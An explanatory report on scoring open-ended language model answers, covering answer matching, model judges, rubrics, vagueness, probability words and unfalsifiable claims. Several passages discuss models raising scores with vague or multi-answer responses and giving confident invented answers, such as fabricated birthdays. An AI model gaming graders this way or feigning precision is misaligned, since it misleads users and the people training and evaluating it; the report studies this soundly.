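# Reliability of language model answers to open-ended questions: vague claims, unfalsifiable claims and how to score them

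## What makes an answer hard to score

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, and chatbots built on such models answer questions in ordinary prose. Unlike a multiple-choice question, an open-ended question has no list of acceptable answers written in advance, and the model replies in its own words. Researchers score these replies to find out how far to trust a model, and developers use scores to train the next one. Scoring is difficult because a well-written reply may contain no claim that can be marked right or wrong.

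It can be hard to decide whether a vague but correct answer deserves a higher score than a specific but wrong one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and requested a day and month only if the model knew them. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. "Sometime in autumn" would have been correct, but it would be just as correct for some ninety other birthdays.

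Marking every answer either right or wrong doesn't help much. Suppose a question asks when an event happened, and it happened in autumn. The answer "15 June" is false and gets zero. If the marking scheme requires a date, "sometime in autumn" also gets zero, even though it is true. If the scheme accepts any true answer, "sometime during the year" gets full marks. People and language models also differ in which answers they accept. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, a model's marks matched human marks on 88.3% of answers. In nearly all the other cases, the people accepted the answer and the model rejected it. Some of these rejected answers fitted the facts but were less specific than they could have been.

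A grader is the person, program or second language model that assigns the score. A language model in this role is called a model judge. A claim is one statement in an answer that could be true or false independently of the others. Graders usually work from something a person prepared beforehand, such as a reference answer or a rubric. A reference answer is one that somebody accepted as correct before the test began, in this case Kalai's actual birthday. A rubric is a written list of criteria that the grader marks as met or not met, or gives points for. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review, describes legal tests since 2025 as converging on one design, in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and a model checks the answer against it.

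### Where the difficulty comes from

Open-ended answers are hard to score partly because nobody can list all the correct ones. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. If the set has one member, a program can just compare two strings. Usually it has a great many, because the same point can be worded in many ways. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found gaps in its own answer lists during development, when models repeatedly gave a valid synonym that the lists lacked. In one small set examined in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), exact comparison with the reference list rejected 48 of the 115 answers that people judged correct.

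Multiple choice avoids the problem by changing the task from producing an answer to picking one, but the options can reveal which answer is correct. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the options alone, without the questions. It still chose correctly 83% of the time on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%.

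Another difficulty is that one answer can contain many claims. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek's model replied with a title, a university and a year, and none of the three chatbots got the title or the year right. If one had got the year right and the title wrong, a single mark for the whole sentence would not show the difference. A page of prose may contain dozens of such claims.

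The remaining difficulty comes from outside the answer, because the fact that would settle the matter may be missing or in the future. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) includes the sample question "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July ..." No grader could have marked an answer to it on 1 July. Answers to "Did the printing press cause the Reformation?" are even harder to score, because historians already have plenty of facts and still disagree about what they show.

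Four kinds of question meet these difficulties in different combinations.

| Kind of question | Example | Can anyone list the correct answers? | Claims in a typical answer | Is the settling fact available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answer | When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | Nearly, apart from rewording | One | Yes |
| Long factual answer | Describe Marie Curie's life and work. | No | Dozens | Yes, for most claims taken singly |
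| Forecast | Who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine? | Only after the event | Often one, perhaps with a probability | Not yet |
| Contested argument | Did the printing press cause the Reformation? | No | Many, joined by reasoning | No single fact would do |

A forecast can move up the table once its outcome is known. When Ukraine's parliament confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko, the question about the prime minister became a short factual one with a name for its answer. No future event will settle the question about the printing press in this way.

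### Answer matching

Answer matching works well for grading short factual answers. A model judge decides whether a free-text answer means the same as the reference answer. For example, if the question asks who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the judge checks whether the answer matches the reference, "Geoffrey Hinton".

1. The model under test sees the question, with no options, and writes "Geoffrey Everest Hinton".
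2. The model judge receives the question, the reference answer and this response.
3. Its instructions ask only whether the response matches the reference in the context of the question. It need not work out whether the response is true.
4. The two names pick out the same man, so the judge returns 1. For "Demis Hassabis" it would return 0.

A program that compared the strings would have failed to match them because of the middle name. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of "Federal Bureau of Investigation", "the FBI" and "F.B.I.", and notes that hand-written matching rules reject some good answers and accept some bad ones.

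The judge's instructions must also define what counts as a match. In their answer-matching study, Chandak and colleagues require the response to carry at least as much information as the reference. The response "Labrador" therefore matches the reference "dog", but "dog" does not match "Labrador", and "sometime in autumn" does not match a date. Numbers must agree to within 1%. Under the instructions in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a response is incorrect if it offers several candidates without choosing one. Chandak and colleagues' instructions allow additional correct answers but have no rule for a list that mixes right and wrong ones. They did not test whether a model could use this gap to raise its score. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues tested this in *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) and found that vague responses and responses with several answers generally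 scored no higher than plain ones.

Chandak and colleagues tested how well matching a model's answer to a reference answer agrees with a trustworthy grader. Having the reference mattered much more than the size of the judge. They used MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check by rule, and measured agreement on a scale that allows for lucky guesses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without one. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. Multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26.

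They then hand-graded responses to exam questions with answers in words, taken from MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science set GPQA-Diamond. The best model judges agreed with a human grader about as closely as a second human did. But the comparison covers only questions that both annotators thought specific enough to answer without multiple-choice options and that had a single correct answer. That left 493 of the 800 questions sampled from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. Matching ought to work on these questions, so the result is an upper limit for open-ended questions in general.

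Later checks on short answers found that model judges agree closely with other ways of scoring. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a model judge and a set of fixed rules gave the same verdict on 99.31% of about 70,000 whole-number answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compares a model judge with two human annotators on 400 short answers and reports near-perfect agreement overall. Agreement was weakest on HotpotQA, where the reference answers are sometimes ambiguous and the two humans disagreed with each other more than the model disagreed with one of them.

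The references used for scoring are often the weak point. Feng and colleagues had people look up the facts behind 400 answers from an existing dataset. They estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marks incorrect are correct, because its references are incomplete or out of date. A model judge given only those references rarely accepted a wrong answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave wrong answers an average of 0.027 and deducted an average of 0.198 from right ones.

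A judge can also fail by ignoring the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told model judges to mark answers against the reference they were given. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the level of chance, because it kept rejecting answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any set. The experiment is artificial, but references do go out of date, and a judge then has to either follow the reference and mark a correct answer wrong or override it, which is no longer answer matching.

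### When the answer is a paragraph

A reply to the Turing Award question might be eight sentences long, naming Hinton in the second and sketching his career in the others. Asking whether this paragraph means the same as "Geoffrey Hinton" makes little sense. The grader needs a rule for how the parts of a reply determine the score of the whole, and the obvious rules are bad.

One rule accepts an answer if any part of it matches the reference. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses a version of this rule for wordy replies, except those that contradict the correct answer or give a listed incorrect one. This is reasonable when the question has one correct answer and the rest of the reply is padding, but applied to a whole paragraph, it would pass a reply with the right name and four invented dates. The opposite rule, which requires every part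 to match, fails a paragraph for including any true detail that the reference lacks. A longer reference doesn't solve the problem, because two good accounts of Marie Curie's life may share only half their claims.

Chandak and colleagues accept this limit. They exclude questions with several distinct correct answers and say that matching does not suit summaries, translations or proofs. They suggest using rubrics instead, or running the answer if it is computer code. Rubrics restore some agreement between graders, though not the near-perfect agreement seen with short answers. *BLUEX v2* (2026) applies rubrics to open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Its two human reviewers agreed at 0.82 on a chance-corrected scale like the one above, and the model judge agreed with them at 0.64 and 0.69. *BenGER* (2026) reports agreement of 0.60 on the pass-or-fail decision alone for long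 solutions to German legal problems.

### Agreement is not correctness

All these figures measure agreement, which doesn't guarantee that a score is valid. A grader is reliable if repeated or independent gradings of the same answer agree, while a score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The string-comparison program that rejected 48 of Feng and colleagues' 115 correct answers is perfectly reliable, because it would reject the same 48 every time, but its score is a poor measure of whether answers are correct.

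Graders that work independently can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models gave the same label on 319 pairs. That label was right for 290 pairs and wrong for 29, and nobody could have told which were which from the votes alone. Unanimous labels were therefore right 90.9% of the time. If each model had erred independently at its usual rate, they would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

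The crowd of annotators may have been mistaken about some of the 29, in which case the validity of the human judgments is in doubt instead of the models'. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found overlapping errors in a different panel, whose ten model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

According to *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, researchers on language technology usually validate an automatic grader by its agreement with human grades, whereas the law requires a grader to apply a stated standard and justify the result. The legal requirement is the better guide for open-ended questions, because someone has to write down what the score is supposed to measure before anyone counts agreements.

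### Scores that train the model

A bad score does more harm when developers train on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. It is part of post-training, the stage after a model has learned the general patterns of language from a large body of text. In the usual version of RLHF, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices and scores answers based on its predictions. The developers then adjust the first model, over many rounds, so that its answers score higher.

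Some newer training methods replace raters' preferences with outcomes that a program can check, such as the answer to a sum. Sarfati and colleagues study forecasting models trained in a similar way. Preferences can cover questions that no program can check, but Khatore and colleagues point out that a rater can prefer one answer to another even when both are wrong. The preferred answer also does not have to contain a claim that anyone could check, so vague language can score well.

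## Vague claims

People call an answer vague for several different faults, and each needs a different fix. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, for terms that have borderline cases, to which the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a man 1.8 metres tall as a borderline case of "tall". Measuring him again wouldn't settle whether he is tall, because his height is already known.

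A case is borderline only if no measurement could settle it, so many doubtful cases are not borderline. A mother may be unable to tell by looking whether her son is obese, but she can settle much of the doubt by calculating his body mass index. "Obese" is vague only because some cases would stay doubtful after every possible measurement. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made this point in a 1902 dictionary entry, attributing the uncertainty to the speaker's unsettled habits of language rather than the listener's ignorance. Graders can resolve some doubts by looking up a fact, but not doubts about borderline cases.

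A vague claim can still be clearly true. For example, any grader can mark "a man of 2.1 metres is tall" as correct. Vague words are a problem only near their boundaries, and the sorites paradox shows how hard those boundaries are to find.

### The sorites argument

The sorites argument is usually attributed to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for "heap", because the original version was about grains of wheat. A version about childhood has two premises and a conclusion.

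1. A human being who is one day old is a child.
2. If a human being is a child at *n* days old, that human being is still a child at *n* + 1 days old.
3. Therefore, a human being who is 36,500 days old is a child.

Premise 1 is obviously true. Premise 2 looks true because a single day seems too short to end a childhood. Philosophers call this indifference to small steps "tolerance". Applying premise 2 once implies that a two-day-old is a child, and applying it 36,499 times implies that a person almost a hundred years old is a child. That conclusion is false and the reasoning is valid, so we have to reject premise 2. But in standard logic, rejecting it means accepting that there is an exact day on which a person stops being a child. Nobody can say which day that is, and most people doubt that there is one.

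The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes several responses to the paradox. Epistemicists accept that childhood has a last day but hold that nobody can discover which day it is. On this view, every claim is either true or false, though even its defenders grant that it is hard to believe. Supervaluationists consider all the acceptable ways of making "child" precise. They count a claim as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Premise 2 is then false, because every precise version has a last day of childhood, though it is not the same day in all of them.

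A grader doesn't have to choose between these theories, because neither gives grounds for marking a borderline claim true or false. Epistemicists think the claim has a truth value that nobody can know, and supervaluationists think it has none. In practice, a grader can borrow the supervaluationist method by testing a claim under several reasonable thresholds and marking it only if the verdict stays the same.

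Adding a third mark for borderline claims creates another vague boundary, because it can be unclear whether a claim is borderline. Similarly, it is no easier to say when twilight begins than when the day ends. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Some of them think it is an illusion, but graders who have a third mark do disagree about when to use it, as the labelled data below show.

### Ambiguous, general and hedged claims

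A claim is ambiguous if it has two or more meanings, as "he bought a bat" does. It is general if it is true in many different situations, even if its boundaries are sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "aunt", which is general because it covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister, but has only one meaning. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may" or "likely", that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim.

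| Kind of claim | Sentence | What it needs | Repaired sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Rents rose sharply last year. | A threshold | Rents rose by more than 10% last year. |
| Ambiguous | The average rent is £1,200. | A choice of meaning | The median rent is £1,200. |
| General | Rents changed last year. | More detail | Rents rose by 6% last year. |
| Hedged | Rents may rise next year. | A probability | There is a 70% chance that rents will rise next year. |

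Claims about a city's rents differ in how easily a grader with a complete record of those rents could mark them. The grader could mark "rents changed" at once. If the median rent were £1,200 and the mean £1,350, the grader would have to ask which one the writer meant by "the average rent is £1,200". If rents had risen by 6%, the grader still wouldn't know how to mark "rents rose sharply". A fall in rents wouldn't refute "rents may rise". It wouldn't refute "there is a 70% chance that rents will rise" either, but somebody could compare many such forecasts with what happened.

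Adding detail to a sentence does not make a vague word in it checkable. In "Rents rose sharply, by 6%", a grader can check the 6% but still cannot check "sharply".

Writers can clear up an ambiguous word by saying which meaning they intended, but they have less authority over a vague one. Someone who wrote "average" can say afterwards that they meant the median, because the word already has that meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. That cut-off is a new rule, even if it is simple, useful and close to ordinary usage. Graders therefore have good reason to fix thresholds before reading any answers, since a threshold picked afterwards could be set to pass or fail a borderline answer.

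Gillon's *Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy* (1990) sets out the best-known linguistic test for ambiguity, the test by contradiction, and contrasts it with separate tests for vagueness and generality. In the test's usual form, a sentence counts as ambiguous if a speaker could truly affirm and truly deny it about the same situation. A speaker pointing at a baseball bat can do this with "that is a bat". "She is my aunt" fails the test, even though there are different kinds of aunt.

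Sources define these categories differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings lie close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall". Some linguists use "vague" for what this report calls general. Many words also belong in more than one category. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean a son or daughter of any age or a young person, vague because the second meaning has borderline cases, and general because both meanings cover boys and girls. "Sometime in autumn", the correct but unhelpful answer about Adam Kalai's birthday, is mainly general. For a birthday on 10 September it would also be ambiguous, because meteorologists start autumn on 1 September and astronomers start it at the equinox.

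### Claims that should not have had a label

Datasets of true and false statements contain vague claims. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) found several in data for testing model editing, which means changing what a model outputs about a particular fact. One was "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", labeled "true".

That sentence is vague in more than one way. Hase and colleagues ask whether it means having no money left after essential expenses, or after holidays and other extras as well. They also ask about the threshold, such as whether someone with $20, $100 or $1,000 left at the end of the month counts. "Half" is slightly vague too, since 47% might or might not be close enough. A survey could report almost any share of Americans by changing the definition and the threshold, so whether the sentence is judged true depends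 at least as much on a decision about wording as on household finances.

Another of their examples, "Los Angeles is known for its food", is labeled "false". A threshold alone would not make it precise, because someone would first have to decide whose opinion counts and whether being known for food means having famous dishes, highly rated restaurants or simply many places to eat. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this multidimensionality and gives "good" and "intelligent" as examples, because speakers can differ over which qualities matter and how to weigh them. Language model answers contain many such words because people often ask which option is best.

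The third example is a prompt about Tom Hanks's profession, with "actor" as the only correct answer. Hase and colleagues note that a Google search lists 13 professions for him. They think a model should respond to all three examples by saying that no one can evaluate the claim objectively as it stands. That seems right for the paycheck claim but wrong here, because "Tom Hanks is an actor" is true and he is not a borderline case. The mistake was assuming that the question had a single answer, and a longer list of accepted answers would correct it.

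The label on the paycheck claim comes from CommonClaim, a dataset that Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) built in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* to find prompts that make a model produce falsehoods. They prompted a version of GPT-3 with openings such as "A weird fact:" and collected 20,000 statements. Two contractors labelled each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge or neither. Casper and colleagues added "neither" after finding opinions, vague statements and obscure ones in the model's output that did not fit the other two labels.

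The two contractors chose the same label for 60.5% of statements. On 11.7%, one chose "true" and the other "false". On the remaining 27.7%, one gave a verdict and the other chose "neither". Most of their disagreements were therefore about whether to give a verdict at all, as expected from higher-order vagueness, although obscure facts must account for some.

The rule for combining the labels hid many of these doubts. If one contractor chose "neither" and the other chose "true" or "false", the dataset kept the "true" or "false". This happened for more than a quarter of the statements. Only 18% were recorded as "neither", and for most of those, one contractor had chosen "true" and the other "false". Both contractors had chosen "neither" for only about 6% of the dataset.

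Casper and colleagues had also removed every statement containing numbers. The word "half" evidently passed this filter, but a version of the claim with a percentage and a dollar threshold would not have. They may have had good reasons for the filter, but it removed many of the statements that would have been easiest to check.

#### How annotators define vagueness

In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked professional linguists to read sentences from model-written meeting summaries and judge whether each had an ambiguity that would make it hard to check against the source. The linguists chose from 16 categories, with separate definitions for vagueness, lexical ambiguity (a word or phrase with more than one plausible meaning in its context) and structural ambiguity (a sentence whose grammar allows more than one reading). In one example, a university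 "implemented new laboratory safety guidelines and online registration for biology courses", and the reader cannot tell whether the safety guidelines are only for biology.

These definitions of ambiguity match the philosophers' well, but the definition of vagueness does not. It applies to a summary that specifies much less than its source, with "many different realities being compatible with the claim made", and it doesn't mention borderline cases. A philosopher would call most such claims general. The definition also requires the reader to be confused about what the claim is, which brings it closer to the philosophical sense. Summaries that merely replace a specific term with a broader one, such as "retriever breeds" for golden retrievers and labradors, fall into a separate category. Even so, a count of "vague" sentences under this definition would include many that a grader could easily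 mark after reading the source.

The linguists found these judgments hard. Before any review, their chance-corrected agreement on whether a sentence had a problem was about 0.40. It rose to about 0.73 after two experts reviewed both annotators' responses and made a final decision. The lower figure is a better estimate of how much independent readers would agree. In the final data, 131 of 770 sentences had a problem. Automatic graders agreed better with human graders when Koupaee and colleagues excluded those sentences.

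They also tried to find the ambiguous sentences automatically. They asked Llama 3 for its verdict 41 times and looked for a split vote, but this scored only 52% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A model can evidently settle on one reading of an ambiguous sentence and return the same verdict every time. Another method had several copies of the model argue for opposite verdicts, then had a model check whether both sides had produced sound arguments. This scored 71.4%, which is better but would still miss many cases.

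### Words of probability

Hedges such as "likely", "probably" and "a real possibility" are vague. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA historian who had worked on the estimate, meant about a 65% chance of an attack, and was surprised to learn that a State Department official had understood something much lower. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what chance they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

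Kent's proposal, in his article *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), was to give a small set of expressions fixed numerical meanings.

| Expression | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | None |
| Almost certain | 93% | Give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | Give or take about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | Give or take about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | Give or take about 10 points |
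| Almost certainly not | 7% | Give or take about 5 points |
| Impossible | 0% | None |

The scheme turns a vague hedge into a general claim with limits, so a reader who knows the table can no longer take "probable" to mean 40%. Some vagueness remains because "give or take about" leaves the limits imprecise, and the scheme has no expression for a probability of 15%.

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Their memorandum gave the plan a "fair chance" of success. According to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), the man who wrote those words later said he had meant about 25%, but Kennedy took them as more encouraging. The landing failed. Better wording might not have changed Kennedy's decision, but the phrase does mislead people. Financial advisers, political analysts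 and journalists at a forecasting workshop gave numbers for "fair chance" that ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

Larger surveys find the same spread. Andrew Mauboussin and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people about such phrases, and most placed "a real possibility" between 20% and 80%. In another survey, the range for "distinct possibility" was 21% to 84%. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, used that phrase about a Russian invasion of Ukraine shortly before it happened. All these figures measure how people interpret the phrases, not how often the events described this way occur. Measuring that would require a record of forecasts and outcomes.

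Official definitions help less than Kent hoped, partly because institutions define the same words differently. "Likely" means 55% to 80% in the standards for US intelligence reports and at least 66% in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so an event with a 60% probability is "likely" only under the intelligence standards. Writers can avoid this problem by putting a numerical probability beside the word.

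#### How language models read and use them

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ten language models to convert expressions of uncertainty into numbers for how confident the speaker was, regardless of the models' own information. Seven models gave human-like numbers. But whether the statement was true affected the models' numbers substantially more than people's.

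A model judge may have to turn hedged answers into probabilities before scoring them. If it reads "probably" as more confident in a statement it agrees with, it gives the answer credit for the judge's own knowledge. Asking the model under test for a probability avoids the conversion.

Models use probability words less consistently than their fluency suggests. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some expressions but not others, and that the match changed when the prompt was in Chinese or mentioned a person's gender. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

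Hase and colleagues describe two places to look for a model's uncertainty: how often it gives an answer, and how it words that answer. When asked for Beyoncé's latest album, a model could answer "Cowboy Carter" 80% of the time, or it could answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it" every time. Someone who reads a single reply can't see the uncertainty in the first case, because the reply contains no hedge. Hase and colleagues think RLHF pushes models towards putting uncertainty into words or leaving it out altogether, but they say nobody yet knows which of the two places reflects what a trained model has learned.

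### When vagueness is honest

Vague language has a real use. A speaker who has seen Safia only from a distance can truthfully say that she is tall, while "she is 183 cm" would be a guess. The listener still learns something. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains how with a model in which "tall" means "taller than some threshold" and the threshold itself is uncertain. For adult men, suppose that it follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that "tall" applies to a man of height *h* is then the probability that the threshold lies below *h*, and a listener updates by Bayes' rule:

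P(*h* | "he is tall") ∝ P(*h*) × P(threshold < *h*)

A listener thinks a man is equally likely to be 175 cm or 185 cm. The threshold for "tall" has about a 16% chance of being below 175 cm and about an 84% chance of being below 185 cm. If the listener hears that the man is tall, the probability they assign to 185 cm should therefore rise from 50% to 84%. Hearing "taller than 180 cm" would have raised it to 100%, which would be a mistake if the speaker wasn't sure.

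A precise answer can mislead because listeners reasonably assume the speaker had grounds for it. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and answered "15 June", the exact date suggested knowledge the model did not have. Any scoring rule that rewards precision alone will encourage such answers.

Rough knowledge usually justifies a general claim, which can still have sharp limits. Somebody who doesn't know exactly how many people attended a meeting can say "between 60 and 80", which is honest and easy to score. The best argument for vagueness is that "around 70" conveys more, because it implies that 70 is more probable than 61 and doesn't imply a sharp cutoff between 80 and 81. This is a good reason to prefer it in conversation, but when an answer will be scored, the model can convey the same information with a best estimate and a range, such as "about 70, and I am 90% sure that it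 was between 60 and 80".

Vagueness is therefore most defensible when the speaker has nothing more precise to say and the listener's choices don't depend on the borderline cases. "It's cold out, take a coat" easily meets both conditions. "Fair chance" met neither, since its author had a figure in mind and the president had to decide whether to go ahead. A grader can often tell whether a model's vague answer was justified by asking for a threshold or a probability. If the model can give one and defend it, the first answer left out something useful. If it gives a different number each time, the vague wording may have been more accurate.

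## Unfalsifiable claims and how much a claim says

A claim with no vague words can still be unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation anyone could make would rule it out. "It will rain in Cairo one day" has no troublesome borderline cases, but no dry spell, however long, would refute it. The term "falsifiable" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to tell science apart from theories that only resemble it.

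In *Science*, a lecture on his early work, Popper (1957) traces the idea to Vienna in 1919, where admirers of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler found confirmation of the two men's theories everywhere. Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior and had to prove their daring, one through a crime and the other through a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that either theory would fail to explain. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, which nobody before him had expected. If Arthur Eddington's expedition had found no shift, that would have been strong evidence against the theory.

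Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky, and that a theory is better the more it forbids. He thought unfalsifiable theories could still have value, and he expected some of Freud's and Adler's ideas to become part of a testable psychology one day. An unfalsifiable claim in a model's answer may also be true and useful, but a grader has no way to mark it wrong, so marking it right means very little.

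### Five ways to avoid being wrong

Suppose somebody asks a language model whether a central bank will cut interest rates this year. All five replies below sound like answers.

| Reply | Why it is hard to mark wrong | A version that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The bank will cut rates if it judges that conditions call for it. | It is true whatever happens. | The bank will cut rates in July if inflation is below 2% in June. |
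| The bank will take a more supportive stance. | Its terms can change meaning afterwards. | The bank will cut its main rate at least once this year. |
| Rates will eventually come down. | It has no date. | Rates will come down before 1 July. |
| Several committee members privately want a cut. | Nobody can get the evidence. | At least two members will vote for a cut in March. |
| The bank could cut rates as early as March. | It says only that something could happen. | There is a 30% chance that the bank will cut rates in March. |

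The reply about conditions is close to a tautology, because whether or not the bank cuts rates, it evidently judged that conditions called for that decision.

A "supportive stance" might mean a cut, a smaller rise than expected or a reassuring speech, and the trouble starts when someone chooses between these after the bank has acted. Popper calls it a "typical soothsayer's trick" to predict things so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail. He also accuses Marx's followers of reinterpreting predictions that had been testable when Marx made them. A claim can therefore be falsifiable on the day somebody makes it and lose that property later, if the speaker is free to say what it meant. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, finds the same habit in talk about AI. People say that AIs can never reason, but they avoid saying that an AI will never beat a human at Go, because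 events could refute that. (In 2016 they did.)

The claim about private opinions, by contrast, is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because a diary or a leaked message could show that no member wanted a cut. But a grader who has access to neither can't score it, so being falsifiable in principle is not enough for scoring. The evidence on the March reply will all be public by April, but it can't refute the reply, because a meeting that ends without a cut doesn't show that a cut was impossible.

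Real forecasts often combine several of these faults. In November 2010 a group of economists, investors and commentators wrote an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, warning that his bond-buying plan risked "currency debasement and inflation". Tetlock and Gardner discuss the letter in *Superforecasting* as a forecast that nobody can score, because it gave no date, inflation rate or probability. By the autumn of 2014 US consumer prices were rising by less than 2% a year. When Bloomberg asked the signatories about the letter, one pointed to the word "risk" and the missing date, and another said there was plenty of inflation on Wall Street, though not in shop prices.

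Tetlock had met such defences before, in his research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected forecasts from political experts over many years and went back to those whose predictions had failed. Some said they had almost been right, or had been wrong only about the timing. Others blamed a shock nobody could have foreseen, or said the conditions they had assumed never came about. Any one of these excuses can be reasonable, but an expert who can choose among all of them after the event never has to admit a mistake.

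### Why such statements feel accurate

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a demonstration in Forer's psychology class. He gave 39 students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later he handed each of them a personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Another statement was that the student was sometimes sociable and at other times reserved, which very little behaviour could contradict.

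The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it 5, eighteen gave it 4, four gave it 3 and one gave it 2, for a mean of 4.26. Dickson and Kelly round this to 4.3 in their review, *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*. The students rated the questionnaire slightly higher, at 4.31. Forer reports that they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements on average. His counts for each statement give a mean of 10.0, a negligible difference.

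Most of the statements were probably true of the students who accepted them. But Forer argued that they were true of almost everybody, so the students' agreement could not show that the questionnaire had measured anything. He gave nobody a sketch based on their own answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a real assessment would have scored higher. The experiment does show that people will give nearly full marks to a description that contains no information specific to them.

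Forer also found no significant relationship between how many statements students accepted and how they rated the questionnaire. One student accepted only five of the statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4. Forer concluded that people make worse mistakes when they judge a sketch as a whole than when they judge its statements one at a time. This is a reason to worry about RLHF, because raters usually compare whole answers.

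### Objections to falsifiability

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, and W. V. O. Quine, an American philosopher, argued that no claim is refuted in isolation. A hypothesis H yields a prediction only together with other assumptions A, for example that the instruments work. If H and A together imply an observation O, and O does not occur, it follows only that H and A are not both true. In the nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the path that astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its calculated path, some astronomers proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist.

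Popper accepted much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he allowed that a single contrary observation is never enough in practice to overthrow a theory. He also let scientists change an auxiliary assumption as long as they aimed at new predictions that could themselves fail, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses both met this condition because astronomers could use them to work out where to point a telescope, and that is how they learned that the Vulcan hypothesis was wrong.

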